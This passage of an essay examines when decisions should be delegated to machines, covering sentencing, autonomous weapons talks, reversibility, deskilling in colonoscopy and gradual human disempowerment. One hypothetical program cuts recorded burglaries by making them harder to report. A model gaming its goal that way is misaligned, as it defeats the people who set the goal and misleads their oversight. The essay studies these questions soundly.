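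Moor thought people could check those reasons. Some decisions have clear standards, such as which horse to back, and a tipster who keeps picking winners doesn't need to explain himself. Others have fuzzy standards, such as what grade an essay deserves. Nobody has a list of the correct grades, so anyone checking a professor's grades has to look at how she justifies them. Moor could imagine a computer judge passing this kind of check, perhaps by citing detailed precedents.

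The check is less informative than it was in 1979. A language model can write a well-argued judgment for either side of a case, so a good argument for its verdict doesn't show that the verdict is right. Examiners could also test the model's consistency by giving it pairs of cases that differ only in the defendant's name and seeing whether the verdict changes, but a consistent judge can still be too harsh.

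Moor's reply works against the claim that computers would judge badly, but Weizenbaum objected even to their correct decisions. He therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy. In the passage Moor quotes, he calls it a "monstrous obscenity" to ask what a judge knows that we can't tell a computer, but he doesn't argue for this view.

### The ban that Moor accepted

Moor rejected three general maxims against computer decisions, but he held that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. We judge other decisions by these goals, and because they are basic, we have no further goals by which to judge them. We want computers to serve our ends, so we have an obvious reason to stop them from changing those ends, for example by putting computers' welfare above people's. Moor thought this prohibition would rule out very little, because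 people seldom change their basic values.

The ban rules out much more if it covers priorities, because ordinary decisions often trade one value against another. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, gives the example of kidney exchanges. A man who needs a kidney may have a sister who would donate one but isn't compatible. An exchange finds other pairs in the same position, so that the sister donates to a stranger and the stranger's husband donates to the brother. Programs already choose the matches, because even maximizing the number of transplants is a hard computational problem.

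But getting the most transplants may not be the right aim. Suppose one plan provides ten transplants, one of them for a child, and another provides nine, four of them for children. The program counts each transplant as 1 and adds a bonus of w if the patient is a child. The plans score 10 + w and 9 + 4w, so the program picks the second if w is more than 1/3. Setting w to 0 is also a choice about priority, since it treats children and adults alike.

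A committee could respect Moor's ban by setting w and leaving the rest to the program. But patients also differ in their general health and in whether they have dependants, and each of these needs a weight. The committee can't look through every plan, because just 40 independent yes-or-no choices produce about a trillion plans. Conitzer points out that if the program draws up a shortlist, it needs some moral reasoning of its own to make sure the list contains a good plan. He and his colleagues have proposed a way for a program to learn its weights from people's judgements, but he says questions remain about how best to get those judgements.

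Many AI agents have no visible weight w. Suppose an agent runs a family's budget and must choose between a better room in the grandmother's care home and a school trip. Nobody has given it a weight, but it puts one good ahead of another whichever it pays for. If Moor's ban covers this case, agents can do hardly anything. If it only stops machines from adopting new ultimate values, it allows a program to settle thousands of priorities that nobody chose.

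A more workable rule is that people must be able to find out which priorities a program follows and change them. The family could look through a month's payments, and the kidney exchange could test its program on invented patients. This rule is weaker than Moor's ban, because the program's priorities stay in place until somebody notices and objects.

### Why automate a moral decision?

Conitzer gives several reasons why people might automate decisions like these, without claiming that the benefits always outweigh the risks. A driverless car has no time to ask a passenger whether to brake or swerve when a crash happens just ahead. A website has too many users for a person to decide which of them should see a sensitive advertisement. A program may also predict a drug's effects better than people can, or may cost less. People judge badly when they are tired or drunk, or when they have something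 to gain. Conitzer imagines a program that holds back an email its user writes after a night of drinking.

The right safeguard depends on why a machine is making the decision. If there are too many decisions for people to make, they can still review a sample, and a larger one when more is at stake. If the decision has to be made very fast, nobody can review it in time, and Conitzer sees no inherent limit on how bad the results could be.

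Human review can also bring back the corruption that automation was meant to prevent. For example, an official who can overrule a program that allocates kidneys might take bribes. Conitzer suggests letting people overrule such a program only if a supermajority of human judges agrees. This would make favouritism harder, but it would also make the program's mistakes harder to correct.

### Four reasons to keep a decision

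One reason for people to keep a decision is that someone must be answerable for it. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, from derivative ones, such as refereeing a match. In her example, a hospital's guidelines put a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. The nurse who followed the guidelines did nothing wrong. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible. Alrawashdeh would let computers make derivative decisions if a person accepts responsibility for them. She would not let computers make original decisions, because then there would be nobody to blame.

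Another reason, closer to Weizenbaum's, is that we owe the affected person a judgement by someone who understands what is at stake. Alrawashdeh argues that we know torture is wrong partly because we have felt pain, so a computer without feelings could know moral facts only superficially. She adds that such a computer can harm people but can't wrong them, any more than a heart attack can violate someone's right to life. Its victims would have nobody to confront. But the people who use the computer can still wrong its victims. If a firm knows that its program cuts off innocent customers and leaves it running, those customers have good reason to resent the firm.

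A decision may also involve an act that loses its meaning when no person performs it. If a company's software sends a customer an apology that nobody at the company knows about, no one has apologised, even if the message is well worded.

Moor's ban suggests a further reason, which is that a mistake in choosing a goal can't be corrected by appealing to that goal. Suppose a city tells a program to reduce recorded burglaries, and the program does so by making burglaries harder to report. Residents can see that this is a failure because they wanted fewer burglaries. If the program had chosen the goal itself, and nobody applied any other standard, the same result would count as a success.

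| Reason | Killing in war | Criminal punishment | Political rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Someone must answer for each attack | Someone must answer for each sentence | Voters must be able to remove those who rule |
| Understanding | Whoever decides to kill should know what death is | Whoever passes sentence should know what prison takes away | Whoever makes the laws should know what it is like to live under them |
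| Meaning | Killing that nobody chose treats people like pests | Only a person can condemn a crime | People govern themselves only if people govern |
| Setting ends | A machine that chose the war's aims would judge the war by them | A machine that chose the purpose of punishment would judge sentences by it | A machine that chose national goals would judge its own rule by them |

### Killing in war

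The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), describes autonomous weapons as ones that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It adds that users probably won't know exactly whom or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

This uncertainty makes it hard to say who is answerable. A commander can answer for launching the weapon, but it seems unfair to blame her for a death she could not have foreseen. The problem shrinks as the weapon becomes more predictable, so it is a better reason to ban unpredictable weapons than to ban all autonomous ones.

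In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the laws of war, for example by killing soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The argument from understanding goes further, because someone who thinks people are owed a human judgement would object to killing by a machine even if it never made such mistakes. A gunner who fires at a distant building may not understand much about the people inside either, but he or his commander has at least chosen to attack them.

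Insisting that a person decide could lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers kill 20 civilians in every 100 attacks they decide on, and a machine would kill 12. Leaving the decisions to soldiers then means eight more deaths per 100 attacks, and most civilians would presumably prefer the lower risk to having a human decide whether they die. But a machine may also make attacks cheaper and therefore more common. If an army carries out more than about 167 machine attacks for every 100 it would otherwise have made, more civilians die, even though each attack kills fewer on average.

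The argument from meaning seems weaker here, because armies don't usually kill enemy soldiers to express something to them. The argument about ends is a good reason for people to decide whether to go to war and what for, but it doesn't show that a person must pick every target.

### What states have agreed to reserve

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A draft by its group of government experts, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the draft's separate statement that people can't transfer responsibility and accountability to machines.

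On 4 September 2026 the experts agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument. Their chair said these include a requirement for control and human judgement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The experts did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

States disagree about what the requirement means. In United Nations transcripts, Turkey says the requirement sets no new legal standard and doesn't call for constant direct human control. At the preparatory meeting, Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. On Russia's view, a state could perhaps say that a general who launched 1,000 drones had controlled everything they hit. Russia also claimed such weapons could significantly reduce harm, but gave no figures.

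The ICRC had asked for two more specific rules, which a July draft did not contain. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus that carried soldiers yesterday may carry only civilians today, so a machine is more likely to make a mistake about a bus than about a tank. But tanks have crews, so even these rules would let a machine make some decisions that kill people.

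In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then met in Geneva. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Any member can block an agreement because the convention requires consensus.

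The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts may still recommend a binding protocol. So far, states have agreed on a general requirement for human judgement, but they have not bound themselves to reserve any particular decision to kill for people.

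Some nuclear powers have been more specific. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. These are political statements, which a later government could abandon more easily than a treaty. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could have built on them, but it ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

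The American and Chinese presidents referred only to the decision, whereas the 2022 statement also covers the actions that inform it. This difference matters if a president has ten minutes to decide and his only information comes from a warning system. He has formal authority over the launch, but the system may have much of the real authority. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

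One good decision by a person doesn't show that people are generally better than machines at recognising false alarms. But people give up much less by keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons than by keeping other decisions. A country whose submarines could survive an attack gains little by having a machine launch its missiles a few minutes sooner, and a mistaken launch could kill millions.

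### Criminal punishment

Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of judges' work, but Alrawashdeh classes that work as derivative because judges apply laws that other people made. By her reasoning, a court could automate sentencing if someone took responsibility for it. Whether judging is derivative depends on how much the law leaves to the judge. A fixed parking fine leaves almost nothing to decide, but when a judge sentences a woman for killing her abusive husband, the judge has to decide how far the abuse reduces her guilt, because no legislature could have described every such marriage in advance.

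In many countries people can't sue a judge over a wrong sentence, so Moor's point that nobody can sue a computer is a weaker objection to computer sentencing than it seems. Judges are answerable mainly because they have to give reasons and a higher court can overturn their decisions. A higher court could overturn a program's sentences too, though the program's written reasons might not explain how it reached them.

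A judge may also understand less than the argument from understanding requires. She knows what it is like to lose time with her family, but she has probably never been in prison, and in a busy court she may have only a few minutes for each case. If courts owe prisoners a judgement by someone who understands what prison would do to them, they also need to give judges enough time to find out, and many courts don't.

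The argument from meaning is stronger for punishment than for war. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from other penalties because it expresses condemnation. When a speed camera issues a fine with little human judgement, the driver can easily miss the condemnation and treat the fine as one more bill. If a program handed down prison sentences in the same way, people might come to see them more as bad luck than as blame.

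But courts could leave the condemnation to people and still let a machine make part of the decision. A jury could find a man guilty, and a judge could tell him in open court what he had done wrong. A program could set the length of his sentence within limits fixed by law, since the sentence would condemn him whether it was 30 months or 36.

Letting judges decide the length of a sentence can be unjust. Suppose two men with the same record commit the same kind of robbery. One judge gives the first man two years, another gives the second man five, and a program would give each of them three. If judges keep the decision, the second man spends two more years in prison than he would under the program. Anyone who relies on the argument from meaning has to tell him that being sentenced by a person is worth those two years. He could answer that the judges' inconsistency spoils the meaning too, since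 he is condemned far more harshly than a man who did the same thing.

It is safe to let a program calculate prison sentences only if people have decided what the sentences are for. A program with the sole aim of preventing further crimes might jail a shoplifter with an 80% chance of reoffending for longer than a murderer with a 2% chance. Most people would reject that because they also think a punishment should fit the crime. If the program had chosen prevention as its only aim, it would have no basis for treating the result as wrong.

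### A non-delegable core of government

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose that governments keep a "non-delegable core" of decisions. It includes decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a human must take part in making each of these decisions, rather than only supervise from a distance or review the result.

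Engin and colleagues argue that public authority is legitimate only if it leads back to a human who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. They do not claim that machines would decide worse. They base their proposal on accountability rather than on the objection they attribute to Weizenbaum, that computers lack compassion and wisdom.

One objection is that people write the rules a program follows. Engin and colleagues reply that decisions in the core are the ones the rules don't settle, so writing the rules doesn't decide the case. They think having one AI system check another doesn't help, because neither can bear responsibility. They give more weight to the objection that a well-designed program may be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept that these are real gains, but answer that the gains don't determine who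 is accountable.

This shows that someone must answer for a decision, but not that the same person must make it. Engin and colleagues themselves describe how ministers traditionally answered to parliament for everything done under their authority, which must have included thousands of decisions they never saw. A minister could answer for a computer program in the same way, as long as she had the power to stop it and could lose her job if it went badly wrong.

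They could reply that her officials were people, who could notice an injustice and refuse to take part. That is an advantage, but it doesn't always help. Some staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme raised concerns, and their managers did not act on them. Engin and colleagues cite Robodebt because the government gradually removed human review of the debt notices, and it then took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case is a good argument for naming the responsible people before a program starts. It is weaker evidence that a person must make each decision, because people had chosen the unlawful method.

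The core could also be enormous. Every parking fine uses coercive power, and refusing someone benefits can leave her unable to eat. Officials who spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 benefit claims would need about 167 hours, and some claimants would wait longer for money they were owed. At ten seconds per claim, the officials would finish in under three hours but would hardly be deciding anything.

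Engin and colleagues recognise that human oversight of such decisions is often nominal. They call part of the problem the accountability-capability paradox. As a program performs better, it becomes harder to second-guess, so people face more pressure to defer to it. They leave open exactly which decisions belong to the core in fields such as immigration or welfare. They also hold that a government fails the public if it rejects a system that would materially improve people's lives, which is a reason to keep the core small.

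Sometimes a pattern of decisions is important enough to reserve for people even though no single decision in it is. Removing one post from a platform rarely threatens anyone's rights, but millions of removals can narrow what the public can discuss. Engin and colleagues want an institution that continuously watches for such patterns and has the power to correct them, rather than a human decision about every post. This is more practical, and it also fits large benefit systems.

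The case for people keeping a decision is strongest when it is about what a government should aim for. Suppose a program made the laws and chose the highest possible average income as its goal. If citizens asked for a shorter working week, the program would count their free time as lost income. They might understand its reasoning perfectly, so this problem is different from Danaher's worry that algocracy, or rule by algorithm, is opaque. In an election, people with other goals can replace the government.

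Human rule has done terrible harm, however. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people in China. A computer program that refused to take grain from starving villages would have saved many of these people, and it would be hard to justify to the villagers letting them die to keep a human in charge.

But this compares a good machine with a dictator, and people can also keep power without giving it all to one man. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. A program could also have reported the true size of the harvest without having the power to set the country's goals. People would still die if the government ignored the report, but fewer would die if voters could remove that government in time.

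## Must people be able to take a decision back?

Voters can take a risk on an untried government because they can remove it later. People who delegate to a machine are in a similar position if they can end the arrangement. Ending it does more than overriding a single decision. A physician can cancel one prescription that a program has ordered, but a hospital that stops using the program prevents it from ordering any more.

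### What the way back is worth

Suppose a benefits office is thinking of letting a program decide claims for two years. There is a 60% chance that the program would make claimants 10 units a year better off than the staff would, and a 40% chance that it would make them 12 units a year worse off. The office will know which after the first year.

| Program | Chance | Two-year total with no way back | Two-year total with a way back |
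|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Bad | 40% | −12 − 12 = −24 | −12 + 0 = −12 |
| Average | | 2.4 | 7.2 |

If the office can go back to its staff after a bad first year, it avoids a 40% chance of losing another 12 units. That option is therefore worth 4.8 units, and the office should be willing to pay up to that much for it, for example by keeping some experienced staff. It will probably never use them, but the money isn't wasted, just as fire insurance isn't wasted in a year without a fire.

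Being able to reverse the decision also makes riskier programs worth trying. The chance that the program is good must be above about 55% for the office to adopt it permanently, but 37.5% is enough if the office can drop it later. People who insist on being able to end a delegation may therefore delegate more.

Being able to take the decision back is worth more the longer the arrangement would last. Over ten years, it would save the office from nine bad years instead of one, so it would be worth 43.2 units. But it can't undo harm that has already happened. If a bad program did 100 units of damage in its first year, the office should decline even if it could take the decision back later.

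This reasoning comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody knows how much it will be worth to people later. Flooding a valley for a reservoir destroys the wilderness permanently, while leaving it alone allows people to flood it later. Since people may learn more in the meantime, leaving the valley alone has an additional value, which economists call quasi-option value. Even someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result benefits from deciding with better information.

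The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes three conditions for this value: an irreversible commitment, uncertainty about its results and a chance to learn more. If the benefits office could never find out whether its program was bad, it would never have a reason to go back, so being able to go back would be worth nothing.

The value of waiting also depends on how the office learns. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. The office would be in that position if a neighbouring town were already using the program. It could wait a year and then adopt the program permanently only if it was good, which would be worth 6 units on average, compared with 2.4 for adopting it permanently now. But if the office can learn only by using the program on its own claimants,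 it will learn nothing by waiting and should instead run a trial that it can end.

### The right and the ability

The office's contract may let it cancel the program at a month's notice. That gives the office a legal right to make the decisions itself again, but to use that right it also needs people who know the benefit rules, records they can read and a way to notice when the program is working badly. If it has dismissed its staff, it may lack most of these.

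Suppose that after a year the office could hire only beginners, who would leave claimants 5 units worse off than the old staff would. The office should still drop a bad program, since losing 5 units is better than losing 12, but the value of being able to return to human staff falls from 4.8 units to 2.8. If the beginners would do as badly as the program, being able to return is worth nothing, even though the contract hasn't changed.

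People can also lose the ability while keeping their jobs, if they stop practising. Bainbridge worried about this in 1983, and there is some recent evidence of it from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it arrived. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients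 afterwards, on days when it was off. The data are compatible with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Whether the doctors had become worse is less certain, because the two groups of patients may have differed. Poland suspended its bowel screening scheme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the groups. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, so those falls might partly be unusually good results returning to normal.

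Another reason for doubt is that even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. That gap could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the AI didn't make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or something else lowered both rates.

If the loss of skill is real, it also affects the evidence about who decides better. The doctors had done better before AI arrived, but a comparison using only the later months would suggest that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted work had already got worse.

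### What later studies found

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. This measure is rougher than the Polish one because it doesn't depend on laboratory tests.

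| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change in either group between the first period and the last. This doesn't rule out a serious loss. The experienced doctors' results are roughly compatible with a fall from 28% to 23%, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last period, one only 14.

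The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a hospital that went back to unassisted doctors would do worse for a few months, but not permanently.

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years and also found no decline in unassisted detection. But doctors may improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

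None of these studies covers doctors who use AI from their first day of training. The Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, the Polish ones had done thousands, and Okumura and colleagues left out examinations by novices. If doctors who train with AI never learn to search without it, they will have no earlier skill to recover.

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and having doctors practise with it switched off.

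Such practice can cause doctors to miss more adenomas. Suppose AI helps a clinic find adenomas in three more patients out of every 100. If the clinic switches it off for 100 patients a year so that doctors can practise, it will miss adenomas in about three of them. Suppose also that without practice, the doctors' unassisted detection rate would be six points lower. Then the practice prevents more missed adenomas than it causes only if the software is out of action for more than 50 patients a year. The clinic might do better to let doctors practise on recordings. Some doctors may also miss no more adenomas while practising without AI, since it didn't help the experienced Norwegians at all.

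### When everyone gives up the way back

A hospital's ability to switch back from software to radiologists may also depend on other hospitals. Suppose 20 hospitals each train radiologists. Any one of them can stop training, save the money and hire from the other 19 if its software turns out badly, so each has a good reason to stop. If they all stop, none of them can switch back, because there will be no newly trained radiologists to hire.

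*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole societies. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these systems can't run without them. People influence the systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but being needed also gives them influence. For example, a government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them educated, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

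If machines did most of the work, produced most of the tax revenue and guarded the streets, people would lose much of their influence. This could happen without any machine seizing power or anyone planning it. A firm that waited for human approval of every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Students who expected machines to take over a job would be less likely to train for it, so human skills could disappear before the machines were ready to do the work.

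Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing one part of the problem may make another part worse. People who lost their wages could vote for the government to share out the profits of AI. But they would then depend on the government for their income, while the government depended less on them for taxes. They might still have the right to vote for a different policy, but they would have less power to make the government carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible" and might lead to extinction.

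One objection is that people have always found new work after machines took over their old jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced people at narrow tasks, whereas AI could compete with them at almost any kind of thinking. That prediction might be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still doing a third of the work, they could go on strike and the government would have to listen. This second objection makes disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't show that people would be safe if progress continued.

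Another objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies with a lot to gain would spend money to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example also shows that the public can win. The public may find it harder to win against an industry that also runs the government's offices and provides most of the government's revenue.

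It is also unclear how much people's influence depends on their being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments try hard to please them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues mention oil-funded states that pay less attention to their citizens, but Norway has a lot of oil money and is still a democracy. They could reply that Norway was democratic before it found oil, and that it still needs its citizens to work. No country has yet run without human labour, so these cases can't show how a government would behave without it.

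The argument is about incentives, and we can't tell from it how likely the outcome is. But it does identify a harm that people have little reason to consider when making each decision to delegate. The 20 hospitals could deal with their version of the problem by agreeing that each will keep training a few radiologists. For whole economies, Kulveit and colleagues propose starting with measurements, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

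### Granting power for good

In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik argued that people can reasonably defer to a computer that knows more than they do, but can't reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be prepared to review, at least periodically, whether the computer is working as they authorised it to, and to revoke its authority if necessary. This is much less demanding than checking every decision, which people often do badly. A hospital could let a program run unsupervised all year and still meet Kuflik's condition with a thorough annual test, provided it could act on the results.

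Kuflik also warned that people who rely on computers too much may lose touch with the experience and insight that went into programming them, which would make people more prone to error. The annual test would be useless if nobody at the hospital could recognise a bad diagnosis. So the duty to oversee computers seems to include a duty to stay skilled enough to do it. He thought some activities were unsuitable for delegation for a different reason, which is that people gain little from handing them over. Having a computer solve your daily crossword is an example, even if you could cancel the arrangement quickly.

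Anthropic takes a similar position on power in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it wants its AI model Claude to have. The company expects to let AI systems do more on their own as people gain reason to trust them, but it considers giving them high-stakes power that people can't revoke a much bigger step. It thinks that step calls for extreme caution and wants to avoid taking it now wherever possible.

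The two-year example supports this caution, since being able to reverse a decision is most valuable when the arrangement would last a long time and people will soon know more. But a company's statement of its intentions doesn't bind its competitors, and Anthropic earns money when people delegate to Claude. Anthropic's position is also easier to apply to a law that gives an AI system permanent control of something than to a gradual loss of skill. Hospitals could all stop training radiologists, for example, without anyone formally agreeing to give up the skill.

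Grants of authority can be set to expire. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions lapse after a period such as 20 years unless renewed. It cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project.

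When a delegation has an expiry date, those who want it to continue have to argue for it. If a city's contract for a program ends every five years, the council has to review its record even if nobody has complained. But renewal can become a formality, especially if the council has no staff left who could do the program's work.

### When a way back does harm

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were heading for each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their automatic collision-avoidance systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they followed him instead of the system. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system even if a controller tells them the opposite.

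The system works only if both crews follow its instructions, so a crew that overrides them also endangers the other. But aviation authorities can still change or withdraw the system. In Moor's objection to the override maxim, passengers cause accidents whenever they take over from their cars. A similar arrangement would suit those cars, which could have no steering wheel while the city kept the power to take them off the road. Kuflik's condition requires only that someone can revoke the machine's authority, not that everyone can do so at any moment.

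People sometimes want a decision they can't take back. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme blocks people who sign up from using licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't cancel early. A gambler who could lift the block with one click would probably do it when he most needed the block. The scheme is an exception to the rule that people should be able to withdraw consent easily, but the gambler chooses the block in advance, and it has an end date.

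Other people can also benefit when someone is unable to back out. Suppose the supplier of the benefits office's program offers a discount to customers who sign for the full two years. The office should accept only if the discount is worth more than the 4.8 units it gives up by committing. For a ten-year contract, the discount would have to be worth more than 43.2 units.

The stakes are higher between countries. Forethought suggests that China might let the United States take the lead in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if the United States could credibly commit to sharing the power and benefits and to respecting China's sovereignty. Such a deal might prevent a dangerous race. But China would have little reason to agree if the commitment had an expiry date, or if the United States could change its mind once it had the technology. If the two countries relied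 on machines to enforce the commitment, neither could take that power back alone, though they could still keep the power to end the arrangement together.

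## May people's way of life be changed because they would be better off?

Ways of life usually change without any negotiation, whereas two governments can at least negotiate before they make a commitment they can't undo. Suppose most households in a town cook in the evening. If enough of them let a program order their meals instead, the greengrocer closes, the school drops its cookery class because few parents want it, and a couple who still like making their own dinner have to drive 20 miles to buy vegetables. Nobody has banned cooking, and none of the families that switched decided that anyone else should stop.

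### The village office

Suppose a village of 100 households has a staffed office where people claim benefits, renew licences and sort out their bills. The council introduces an automated service that lets people do all of this from home. Eighty households prefer it, and each gains 10 units of welfare. The other 20 would rather deal with a clerk. If the office closes, each of them loses 15 units because they find the service hard to use and miss the company. The gains come to 800 units and the losses to 300, so replacing the office with the service makes the village better off by 500 units.

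The council could also keep the office open alongside the service, at a cost equivalent to 200 units. If the 80 adopters pay, each gives up 2.5 units and still comes out 7.5 ahead, while the other 20 lose nothing. The village gains 600 units in total and nobody is worse off, so this is a Pareto improvement. But each adopter would gain another 2.5 units if the office closed, and adopters have 80 of the 100 votes.

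The answer changes if the office costs more to run.

| Cost of keeping the office open | Each adopter's gain if it stays open | Village's gain if it stays open | Village's gain if it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.5 | 600 | 500 |
| 300 | 6.25 | 500 | 500 |
| 400 | 5 | 400 | 500 |
| 900 | −1.25 | −100 | 500 |

Keeping the office open is better for the village as a whole as long as it costs less than the 300 units its users would lose. If it costs 400, closing it is better by the welfare criterion, even though the 20 users haven't agreed.

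The adopters could try to pay the 20 households to agree. If the office closes and each adopter gives up 3.75 units, each household can receive 15 units. Nobody is then worse off, and adopters keep 6.25 units instead of the 5 they would have if they paid for the office. But suppose one of the 20, a widower who talks to the clerk every Tuesday, turns the money down. If he would be worse off with the money than with the office, the council has underestimated his loss, which is more than 15 units. If he admits that he would be just as well off, but denies that his neighbours have the right to change his way of life by paying him, then welfare and consent really do conflict.

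At a cost of 900, the adopters would be better off giving up the automated service than paying for both. If the 20 could insist on keeping the office, they would deprive their neighbours of 800 units to avoid losing 300. Few people would think that fair. A defender of consent therefore has to limit what the 20 can refuse. They may refuse to let a program handle their affairs, but it doesn't follow that their neighbours must pay for a clerk whatever the cost.

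### Closing without a decision

The office may close without a council vote. Suppose it costs 200 units and the council starts charging its users. Each of the 20 households pays 10 units, which is less than the 15 it would lose if the office closed. The village still gains 600 in total, but the 20 are now worse off than before the service arrived. If seven of them die, move away or stop using the office, the remaining 13 would each have to pay more than the 15 units it is worth to them, so it closes.

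Even the adopters can end up worse off. Suppose everyone enjoys meeting neighbours at the office, and each household that stops going makes every other household 0.15 units worse off. Each household gains 10 units by adopting the service, whatever the others do, so all 100 adopt it. But each also loses 99 × 0.15, or about 15 units, because the others have stopped going, so everyone ends up about 5 units worse off. The households consented only to the service, since nobody asked them whether they would accept an empty office.

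Some governments make the firms that automate pay for the older option. British banks have closed thousands of branches as customers moved online. Since 2024, the largest banks have had to assess whether a closure would leave a gap in local access to cash, and fill any significant gap. They often do so with a "banking hub" that several banks share. The banks presumably pass some of the cost on to customers who never visit a hub, much as the adopters in the village pay for the clerk.

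### Keeping what is valuable

So far, the office has been valued only for what its users get from it. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought such calculations leave something out. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defended a bias in favor of keeping what is valuable, even if something more valuable could replace it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes his example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen objects that this person treats the statue as a mere container for beauty.

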